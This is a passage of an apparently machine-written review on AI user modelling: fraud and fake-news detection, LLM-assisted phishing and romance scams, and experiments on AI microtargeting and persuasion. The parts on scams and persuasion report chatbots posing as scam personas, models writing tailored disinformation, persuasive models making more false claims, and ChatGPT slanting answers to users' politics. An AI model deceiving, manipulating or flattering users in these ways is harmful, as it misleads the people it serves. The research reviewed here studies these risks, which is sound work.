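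*Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated readers on real people. Its system, DAUD, writes a profile of each user and predicts which stories that user will repost. When a prediction is wrong, it revises the profile and tries again. It then uses the profile to predict the user's reactions to other stories. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

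| Method | Politics | Entertainment | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 64 | 43 | 62 |
| BERT, a small model that reads only the story | 86 | 51 | 53 |
| *DELL* | 91 | 79 | 81 |
| MMHT, which uses readers' behaviour but no large language model | 95 | 87 | 89 |
| DAUD | 96 | 89 | 92 |
| Best rival, with no training on the topic | 76 | 72 | 71 |
| DAUD, with no training on the topic | 78 | 73 | 73 |

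Readers' real behaviour seems to contribute more here than the language model, since MMHT performs almost as well as DAUD without using a language model. Both do much worse on topics they haven't seen before. Platforms most need help with new topics, because they have few labelled stories to learn from during the first weeks of a pandemic or a war. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (2025) found that training even a small model for this kind of task often works better than prompting a larger one.

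A detector can also classify a story using only who shares it. *Effective and Efficient Rumor Assertion Over Large-Scale Social Networks* (2026) gives each user a set of probabilities. P(R | R), for example, is the chance that the user responds to a friend's rumour with a rumour, and P(T | R) is the chance that the user responds with the truth. This approach is hard to evade by rewriting the story, but it can be unfair, because a true report from someone who once shared many rumours will look false.

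### Explanations and false accusations

Staff who review alerts need to know why the system raised them. Fraud analysts often compare a suspicious payment with similar past ones, and *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) automates this comparison. Ordinary software finds the similar payments and calculates how much each feature contributed to the risk scores. A language model then explains the difference between the scores, and another program checks the explanation against the recorded evidence.

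That check should catch invented facts, but it can't show that the customer is a fraudster. An explanation might be right that the score was high because the money went to a new recipient in another country, even though the customer was paying for her sister's wedding. A reviewer who reads only this explanation relies on the same clues as the detector, and so may correct few of its errors.

Content detectors can mistake jokes for rumours. In an example from *RAAR* (2026), a tweet claimed that Vladimir Putin had died after falling off a weasel that was riding a woodpecker. A model labelled it a rumour, apparently because of the phrase "heard it from a good source". Tan and Jiang note that some detectors also tend to flag text written by language models as fake news, even when it is true. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve the English in an accurate post could therefore have it flagged as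 false.

The harm to a wrongly flagged person depends on what the company does next. A label on a post is embarrassing, and someone who loses a social media account can lose their photographs, contacts and customers. A frozen bank account is worse, because the person may be unable to pay rent or buy food while the bank investigates. The company may also refuse to explain its decision in detail because the explanation would help real fraudsters. An honest customer then has to disprove an accusation without knowing what it is. Feng and colleagues recommend using their bot detector only for initial screening and leaving the decision to people.

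### Screening everyone

In the worked example, the detector examines 199 honest accounts for every fraudulent one. Critics can reasonably call this surveillance, because the company watches everybody, has no reason to suspect most of them, and keeps a record of what is normal for each person.

The best reply to objections to screening is that fraud has victims too. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited in *FAA Framework* (2025). Screening can prevent some of these losses. In October 2024, the US Treasury announced that better fraud detection had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fiscal year 2024. About $1 billion of this came from using machine learning to identify cheque fraud faster. The total includes the results of measures that didn't use AI, and it doesn't account for the harm to honest people whose payments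 were delayed by screening.

That cost belongs in the calculation. If each fraud the detector stops saves L and each wrongful block costs an honest person C, the detector in the example does more good than harm when

4,500L > 19,900C,

which means that L must be more than about 4.4 times C. With the second check on new evidence, L need only be about a quarter of C. Even then, the savings go mostly to the company and the people it protects, while the costs fall on the people it wrongly blocks, so a fair system would also need quick appeals and compensation.

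The reply is also stronger for screening payments than for screening phone calls. A bank has to process its customers' payments anyway, and most customers expect it to look for theft. Listening to every phone call to find the few scams is much more intrusive, and it also exposes the person at the other end. *One Size Fits All?* proposes removing private details from call transcripts before a model reads them, with settings that suit different users. Ferrara (2026), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, suggests federated learning, in which companies train a shared detector without handing over their users' data.

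These methods limit who sees the raw data, but the system still assesses every user. To recognize an unusual payment, a bank has to learn what its customer's ordinary month looks like, including her pharmacy, her church and the day her wages arrive. These methods don't stop the bank from using that profile to sell her a loan.

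## Using profiles to defraud people

A fraudster who knew as much about a customer as her bank does could pose as her pharmacist, or ask her to donate to her church's roof repairs the day after she is paid.

Phishing messages try to get a click, a password or a payment, and most go out in near-identical copies to thousands of people. Spear phishing instead uses facts about one chosen victim. A language model can help a fraudster by inferring something about the victim, or just by writing good prose in any language at almost no cost. If fraudsters benefit mostly from the cheap prose, people can't protect themselves much by revealing less about themselves.

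### Where knowledge of the victim helps

Romance-baiting scams show the stages of a fraud clearly because they are slow. A scammer befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, mainly survivors of trafficking.

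Scammers rely heavily on profiles to choose their targets. One worker described having to learn each person's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied slowly or kept expressing doubts. This is user modelling done by hand, and the workers could get much of the information just by asking.

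A scammer usually needs little knowledge of the target to invent a believable pretext. A notice about a missed delivery is plausible to almost anyone, and an offer of research work is plausible to almost any student. Facts about the individual matter more when the target is rare and valuable, such as the one employee who can approve a large payment.

A scammer mostly needs fluent text to sound credible. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it mainly to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. Polishing and translating don't require the model to infer anything about the victim.

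Sustaining a relationship with the victim requires replies that fit what they wrote earlier, so it helps to remember details such as a sister's operation. It also requires patience and prompt answers, which may matter just as much.

The final demand again depends on a profile, because the scammer has to judge how much the victim can pay and when the victim is trusting enough to pay it. The gangs gave this stage to their most skilled staff, and insiders considered it too important to leave to software.

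### Phishing experiments

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested automated profiling on 101 people recruited around universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field, and expected targeted marketing emails. For half of them, software searched the web and wrote a profile of each person, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write a personalized email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. A fraudster who started with only a common name would probably get worse profiles.

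The other half received either an adapted old spam email or an email written by human experts, who sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join research projects.

Three other studies help interpret the results. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), by some of the same researchers, tested GPT-4 a year earlier. *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018) sent mass emails to 1,350 students before fraudsters had capable language models. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) sent 108 older volunteers in California AI-written emails aimed at older people as a group, with offers such as free coffee at a charity event.

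| Study | Message | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| *Phishing in an Academic Community* | Three mass emails | 42%, 45% and 78% |
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | Generic | 19–28% |
| | Written by GPT-4 | 30–44% |
| | Designed by hand with expert rules | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | 12% |
| | One expert email for the whole group | 54% |
| | Individual AI emails | 54% |
| | Individual AI emails, checked by a person | 56% |
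| Heiding and Lermen | AI emails for older people in general | 11% of people, 4.5% of emails |

The individual AI emails drew four and a half times as many clicks as the adapted spam, but personalization was not the only difference. The expert email had no individual details and did as well as the AI emails. In 2018, 78% of students clicked on one mass email. A pretext that suits the whole group therefore seems to explain most of the gain.

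The individual details had some effect on how people saw the emails. Of the recipients who explained their reaction, about 40% in the AI groups said personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true click rate for the automated emails could be from about 35% to 73%. The study could also easily have missed a moderate benefit from profiling. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to work less well on a large, varied list of people, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

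AI's progress since 2023 is also less clear than its match with human experts suggests. The automated emails did better than GPT-4's had, but they matched the experts' emails partly because the experts' click rate was lower than in the earlier study.

The low rate among older people doesn't show that group-level messages fail. These volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them cautious. The offers they received were also quite different from those sent to the students.

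All these studies counted clicks rather than thefts. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study of emails built from public social media posts, measured how suspicious the emails seemed to readers, because testing real attacks on the people they target would be unethical.

### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could win someone's trust over several days. Twenty-two people spent a week chatting on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee, and the other was a system built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The partners had similar invented backgrounds and kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partner persuaded 18% (about four).

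Participants also reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. One described it as a very good listener. The system kept daily summaries of each conversation, which served as a kind of profile, but the researchers didn't test a version without them. The result could come from the system's memory of people's lives, its tireless attention, or both.

The comparison was also uneven. The human partners had six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some participants may simply have preferred one app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over one's savings.

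### Cases reported by AI companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one of the clearest examples of profiling found in criminals' own conversations with chatbots. A scam that probably operated from Cambodia advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them, and workers using ChatGPT then pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". ChatGPT also produced daily reports that listed each victim with a "kill" value, the amount the gang hoped to take in the final demand.

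The profiles mattered here, but AI contributed little to them. The advertising platform found men with expensive tastes, and the scammers calculated the kill values themselves. The same report describes fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. People who answer such an advertisement reveal that they have been defrauded before, which is very useful for a scammer to know. These scammers used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

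A second Cambodian network, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at once. It used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and keep records of its workers' debts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest case, in which a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps where Claude played the person behind about three-quarters of the profiles. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy coins to keep chatting. The personas followed a fixed sequence of conversational stages. The company's software tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot, but otherwise the report describes a mass-produced scam that didn't rely on knowing each victim in detail.

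In-depth research on individuals is more prominent in espionage than in fraud. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), an Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that the target would respond to. A North Korean group whose members pose as recruiters used Gemini to research defence companies, job roles and salaries. Anthropic describes another Iran-linked group that used Claude to automate research on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

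Anthropic (2025) also lists a criminal case in which someone used Claude to analyse stolen data and profile the victims. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers asking models to map the finance and human resources departments of large companies, which helps them tailor messages to staff with access to money or sensitive data.

These reports can't show how common profiling is. Each company sees only the use of its own models, and Anthropic describes its cases as notable rather than typical. OpenAI's evidence about losses comes mainly from what the scammers typed, which the company could not verify. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a spy may need one particular official and can justify days of research, whereas a romance scammer can abandon an unpromising victim and try the next.

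### What the official figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) included a section on AI in its annual report for the first time this year. In 2025 it received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. These complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints and accounted for 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $21,000. But investment scams, which tend to cause large losses, made up 71% of AI-related losses ($632 million) and only 41% of losses overall, so the gap doesn't show that AI doubles what a scam earns.

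SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a minimum, and the FBI also says the figure may be too low. A victim may notice a faked video but cannot know that a model translated a love letter or picked them from a list. If the insiders' accounts of daily ChatGPT use are typical, AI was involved in a much larger share of romance-baiting losses than victims report.

But the figure measures losses in cases where someone mentioned AI, so it could also include losses that AI didn't cause. Some victims may mention AI because a fake investment scheme promised profits from an AI trading program. Others may have lost money to a scam that would have worked equally well with a human-written script. The figure also doesn't separate profiling from other uses of AI, such as translation or faking voices.

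Other categories have the same problem. IC3 lists $8.6 billion in losses to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud, and a romance-baiting victim could reasonably report the loss under either category. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that people over 60 lost about $7.7 billion that year, but it's unclear from that total whether fraudsters chose them for their age.

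### Why poorer people could become worth attacking

Cheap profiling could change who receives a tailored attack, even if it doesn't make each attack more persuasive. Let c be the cost of approaching one person, p the chance of stealing from them, and L the amount stolen. The fraudster's average gain per person is

pL − c.

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measured.

| Approach | Cost (c) | Chance of success (p) | Average gain if L = $200 | Average gain if L = $2,000 |
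|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same message to everyone | $0.01 | 0.1% | $0.19 | $1.99 |
| Tailored by hand | $3.00 | 1% | −$1.00 | $17.00 |
| Tailored by a model | $0.10 | 1% | $1.90 | $19.90 |

The costs in Heiding and colleagues' study are at least realistic. Researching and writing to one person by hand took them about 34 minutes, which would cost about $3 at a low wage, while using their software cost about four cents.

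With these inputs, tailoring a message by hand is profitable only if the victim can lose more than $300. Using a model lowers that threshold to $10. The person with $2,000 was already worth the effort, so automation adds little to the fraudster's gain from them. The person with $200 used to receive only bulk messages but is now worth a personal one.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that tailoring makes success ten times as likely. If tailoring only doubled the chance to 0.2%, a message tailored by a model would gain $0.30 from the poorer person, slightly more than bulk mail. If it made no difference, bulk mail would be better because it is cheaper. Individual and shared emails did equally well in the 2024 experiment, which is a reason to doubt a tenfold increase.

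Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times as profitable. For a fraudster on Russian wages who defrauds a middling share of the people who click, they estimate a profit of $95 an hour with automated emails and a loss of $2 an hour with emails written by experts. But they count half an hour of expert work for each recipient, although the experts sent one email to the whole group. Spreading that half hour over 25 people would turn the loss into a profit of about $81 an hour. AI's advantage would then be fairly small for a group with shared interests, and much larger when each person needs a different message.

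Their estimate also takes the share of clicks that lead to a payment from legitimate marketing, and leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. That may be where the bottleneck is. A fraudster needs accounts to receive the money, a way to launder it, and sometimes people to pressure the victim. If these cost k for each successful theft, the average gain becomes

p(L − k) − c.

If k is $200, a person with $200 is not worth attacking even if profiling is free, but a person with $2,000 still is. The insiders' accounts support this objection, because the gangs had people make the final demand and launder the money. The insiders also told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI models.

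The objection is weaker for frauds that collect small sums automatically. The company behind the dating apps that Anthropic found could take small sums from thousands of people without a specialist handling each payment, because the apps charged users through in-app purchases and other payment processors. Model prices have also fallen quickly since the interviews.

### Defenders have the same tools

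Language models can be used to detect phishing emails as well as write them. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious various emails were, it detected 97% of 363 phishing emails. It caught all nine written by experts but only 81% of the ordinary ones from online databases. It flagged none of the legitimate emails, but the test included only 18. A detector that wrongly flagged one in ten legitimate emails would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18.

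Fraud is harder to detect when each message is harmless on its own. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them because ordinary messages, such as asking about someone's day, don't break any rules. To detect the fraud, a filter would have to monitor the relationship for weeks, which raises the same privacy problem as screening phone calls.

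The payment may be easier to stop. A retired physician aged 85, one of the older volunteers who clicked on a test email, told Heiding and Lermen in an interview that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

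## Using profiles to persuade and mislead

Campaigns and companies may profile people to change what they believe, buy or vote for, whereas fraudsters do it to take their money. Persuasion means changing someone's opinions or behaviour through communication. It becomes manipulation when it bypasses the person's judgement, for example by exploiting a fear or hiding who is speaking. Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads deliberately.

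Whether a message is tailored is a separate question from whether it is true. A health service might truthfully tell a new parent that a flu vaccination helps protect the baby, and a shift worker that the clinic opens on Sundays. A rumour that the vaccine kills people is false even if everyone receives the same version.

Microtargeting means fitting a message to the inferred traits of one person or a small group. The argument that language models make it dangerous has four premises:

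1. A model can infer people's traits from what they write or do.
2. It can fit a message to those traits.
3. Fitted messages persuade more than ordinary ones.
4. This advantage survives outside experiments.

Models infer many traits fairly well, though personality is harder, and they can adapt what they write to the reader. In one dialogue in *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a test of persuasion, someone complained that a protest "blocks traffic and bothers my friends". The model inferred that practical points would work better than principles and changed its approach. But a message can suit someone's outlook without changing their mind, so most of the dispute is about whether tailored messages are more persuasive.

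### Evidence that tailoring works

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. The researchers had GPT-3 and ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for particular kinds of people, using prompts as simple as a request for an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Participants rated the messages and took tests of personality or values. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. For example, extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts, but tailoring to agreeableness didn't work.

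Most of these studies compared messages written for different types of people. Only the last compared tailored ads with generic ones, which is the comparison an advertiser needs. The researchers measured the personalities of 297 people, and months later ChatGPT wrote ads based on each person's most distinctive trait. Participants said how much they would pay but did not buy anything. Those who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic ad. The difference for Nike trainers was not significant.

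*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than when they debated a person who didn't have them.

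That figure combines the effect of the facts with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a person's, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect of the facts alone is therefore roughly

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

or 49% higher odds. This is only just significant (p = 0.04), and each of the two GPT-4 groups had 150 debates, so the true effect could be much smaller. The facts made no visible difference to GPT-4's writing style. Salvi and colleagues suspect that they changed which issues it raised. Human debaters did no better when they had the same facts.

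Warning people about tailoring may not protect them. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, but this did not significantly change the effect of tailoring. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads in three studies, and the tailored ads were still more persuasive.

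### Evidence against a large effect

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger test, with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some messages used up to nine true facts about the reader, such as age, occupation and party, while others used false facts or none.

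Readers of the generic messages moved 6.20 percentage points further towards GPT-4's position than people who read nothing. Correctly tailored messages moved readers by 4.83 points and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between correctly tailored and generic messages could be due to chance, but there was no sign that tailoring helped. Tailoring messages to nine facts about the reader worked no better than tailoring them to one.

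Hackenburg and Margetts offer three explanations. The best argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also misjudge what a group believes, or reduce a varied group to a stereotype that puts its members off. In their later *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree that their result doesn't rule out AI making personalization work, because they tested only one model and one kind of prompt.

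Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) then tested conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models and rate their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the model's replies. The simplest added the person's initial view, and their reasons for it, to the prompt. The other two also used nine facts about the person, such as age and party, to train the model or to choose between its possible replies.

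| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the replies | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing one message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

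The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalization added about a twentieth of that. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. By that measure, personalization had about the same effect as one or two more claims.

The comparison probably understates how much models gain from adapting to people. Conversations averaged seven turns, and participants could explain their views as they went along, so the models without personalization could respond to the same reasons a few minutes later. The 0.43 points measure only what a profile adds when participants are already talking about themselves.

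Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message, nor were interactive ones.

### Why the experiments disagree

The apparent benefit of microtargeting depends heavily on what it is compared with. On support for NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that correctly tailored messages moved people by 5.62 points and wrongly tailored ones by only 0.96. A study that compared only these two would have reported a large benefit from microtargeting. But the generic message moved people by 8.37 points, so GPT-4 would have been more persuasive without any information about its readers.

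The tasks also differ. An ad for Rome can truthfully promise nightlife to one person and museums to another, but an argument for sanctions against China has less room to vary. In the debates of Salvi and colleagues, participants argued for an assigned side, and in most conditions they ended up agreeing with it more. The exception was when they debated GPT-4 with personal facts about them, so part of its success may have been that it stopped people from persuading themselves.

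Matz and colleagues mostly used measured personality traits and values, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographic facts, which are easier to obtain but reveal less about what a person cares about. Results also depend on the outcome measured, because people often rate a tailored message as more persuasive without acting differently. Matz and colleagues found weaker effects on what people would pay than on their ratings.

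"Personalization" can also mean different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) distinguishes signalling that a message is for the reader, telling readers something about themselves, and matching the content to their motives. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 not to reveal that it knew anything about the reader, so they tested only content matching.

### Experiments from 2026

Newer experiments have not settled the question. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026), participants received a bonus of ten cents in real money, which they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Each charity had a short appeal written by a person or by GPT-4.5. Some appeals matched the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were suited to a very different person.

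In the first study, with 658 people, matching did not significantly increase donations. In the second, with 642, matched appeals received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, but the second used new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. That change may explain some of the gain from matching, although the analysis found no clear difference between human and AI appeals in how much matching helped.

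A wrong profile can cost more than a right one gains. Participants could like or dislike each appeal, which counted as 1 or −1. In the second study, GPT-4.5's appeals averaged 0.68 when correctly matched, 0.65 when generic and 0.46 when wrongly matched. If a profile is right with probability q, tailoring raises the average only when

0.68q + 0.46(1 − q) > 0.65,

which requires q to be above about 86%. The wrong profiles in this experiment reversed a person's gender, politics and religiosity all at once. A real system would more often get one trait wrong, so it could probably tolerate more errors. Even so, most experiments gave the model facts that participants had supplied themselves, which makes microtargeting look more effective than it would be with inferred traits.

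*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examined which strategies were associated with larger changes of opinion. Tailored messages (0.08) and questions about the user (0.09) had small positive coefficients, while calls to action had a much larger one (0.38). The models may have used these strategies on different kinds of people, so the figures don't show what caused the changes. Named sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion (0.01), which doesn't fit well with the British experiments, where facts were important.

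Chatbots can also influence people strongly just by promoting something. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 22% when the products appeared in search results. Labelling the products as sponsored and warning participants in advance lowered the 61% only to 56%.

### Outside the laboratory

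*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) says that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for text conversations with the public. Their use of AI doesn't show how well these conversations work. Participants in experiments are paid for their attention, but voters aren't and can close the chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues regard the need for people's attention as perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion, because the long, detailed conversations that worked best are also the hardest to get people to have.

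A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial change in their views. If the gain from personalization fades at the same rate, it would shrink from 0.43 points to about 0.17.

Tailoring costs almost nothing, so even a tiny gain can be worth having in a close election. That is a good reason for a campaign to try it, but not evidence that it will change many votes. A better objection to these experiments is that they fixed the issue and varied only the argument, so they couldn't measure other uses of a profile. A real campaign can use profiles to decide which issue to raise with each voter, or whom to leave alone. It can also make incompatible promises to different groups, possibly without anyone outside the campaign seeing all of them.

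### More persuasion, more false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% (six or seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate.

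The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, the model makes false claims because it runs out of good facts when it has to produce many. Either way, the model misinforms the listener, and it can do so without a profile of them.

### Disinformation for chosen groups

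*Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would write false news for a particular audience. It used six false stories, including claims that planes spray "chemtrails" and that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs. Six models wrote articles for seven groups, such as students, parents, rural residents and European conservatives. The requests either left out the audience, named it, or named and described it. This produced 2,268 responses.

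Google's Gemma refused about two-thirds of the requests. Falcon, an older model, refused between 7% and 16%, depending on how the researchers counted. GPT-4o, Llama, Mistral and Vicuna refused at most 5%. When they didn't refuse, all the models except Falcon mostly tailored the articles well to the intended group. They did best with European conservatives and worst with students and city residents.

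Refusals were less common when the request specified an audience. The paper reports rates of 5.2% with no audience, 4.5% with a named one and 3.5% with a described one. These seem to be shares of all 2,268 responses, because they add up to the overall refusal rate of about 13%. Within each type of request, the rates would be roughly 16%, 14% and 11%. The reason for the drop is unclear. A detailed audience may make a request look like ordinary marketing, but it also makes the prompt longer, and Zugecova and colleagues say that the extra length alone might explain the drop.

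Three programs that detect machine-written text recognized, on average, 91% of the articles written for no particular audience and 88% of those written for a described one. The best program recognized nearly all the articles in both cases. The researchers didn't test the articles on readers, so these results don't show whether they would persuade anyone. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may refuse more often.

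Health disinformation is also easy to produce in bulk. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* describes a test in which publicly available models quickly wrote 102 blog articles with tailored false health claims. Someone who runs an open model can choose one that rarely refuses such requests.

### An assistant that agrees with everyone

An assistant can give users answers that suit their politics without anyone running a campaign, if it infers their views and selects facts or priorities to match. Each answer may be true and reasonable, but two neighbours who ask the same question could come away with different ideas of what matters, and neither would know what the other had read.

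In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested this with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. They created one persona with views typical of Republican voters on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, another with views typical of Democrats on the same issues, and a neutral one with no stated views. They gave ChatGPT the views either as custom instructions or through its memory, without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new chat.

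The clearest differences came from three broad questions. These are the main points of ChatGPT's answers with custom instructions.

| Question | Republican persona | Democratic persona |
|---|---|---|
| Three ways to improve America | School choice and civic education; border security; term limits for Congress | Funding for public schools; automatic voter registration; clean energy |
| The three biggest problems in the world | Conflict between major powers; inequality and inflation; AI and misinformation | Climate change; inequality; the decline of democracy |
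| Three ways to improve the world | Strong families and communities; less regulation; secure borders | Education for all; action on climate change; peace and human rights |

Other answers differed less. ChatGPT chose much the same scientific developments for every persona and described the effects of climate change in similar terms. Its choice of news stories changed from day to day, but not in any pattern that matched the personas. It always agreed that voter registration should be necessary, but mentioned problems with the current system only to the Democratic and neutral personas. It told the Republican persona more about the drawbacks of immigration.

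Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared. For two answers with sets of distinct words A and B, the similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of words in both divided by the number in either. The neutral answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to 0.32 with the Democratic persona's and 0.25 to 0.26 with the Republican persona's. The researchers take this as support for earlier findings that ChatGPT leans left. But the lowest average, 0.23, was between the two sets of answers for the Republican persona, one from custom instructions and one from memory. If politics explained most of the wording, those two sets should have been among the most similar.

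The researchers collected only one answer per condition for most questions, but a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. To know how much of the difference came from politics, they would have needed many answers for each persona, including a neutral one. They also didn't check whether the answers were true.

The personas also stated their opinions very plainly. After 20 messages, ChatGPT had saved nothing about the Republican persona's opposition to diversity programmes, so the researchers explicitly told it to remember this. The study therefore shows how ChatGPT responded to strong political statements, but not what it would infer from months of questions about recipes and spreadsheets. Jain and colleagues used students' real chats and found such a shift only where the model had judged a student's politics accurately.

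Karadal and Keküllüoğlu didn't test whether such answers change anyone's opinions. There is reason for concern, because information about a user can make some models more sycophantic, and *Tailored to you* describes a study in which personalization led users to see the AI more as a friend than as a tool. People may check a friend's answer less carefully than a stranger's advertisement. But confirming what people already think is a weaker effect than changing their minds, and it would be hard to detect in experiments that look for changes of opinion.

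Karadal and Keküllüoğlu suggest that assistants stop personalizing when someone asks for information. One way is to generate several neutral answers and give the user the points that appear most often. This would make answers more consistent, but it would repeat any bias the neutral answers share.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

Tailored conversations can also correct misinformation. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory explain it, and their reasons for believing it, to a language model, which then argued against those reasons. The researchers report that this reduced belief by about 20% among 2,190 believers and that the effect lasted two months. Someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale of belief would typically end at about 64. This is a large change for views that many people consider almost impossible to shift, though most such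 people would still be believers.

The comparison group talked to the model about an unrelated subject, so the experiment shows that the conversations worked, but not how much of the effect came from tailoring the argument to the person. A generic list of evidence against the theory might have had some of the same effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that supplying relevant facts matters a great deal.

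Later work on counterspeech (replying to harmful posts instead of removing them) gives some support to tailoring. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that replies adapted to their context can persuade better. It also notes that researchers have studied personalized replies relatively little.

In the conspiracy conversations, the model uses a person's reasons for a belief, whereas microtargeting uses their personal traits. Someone who believes the moon landing was faked because the flag appears to wave needs an explanation of the flag, whatever their age, income or party. They can give that reason in one message, so the model doesn't have to infer anything about them or keep a profile afterwards.

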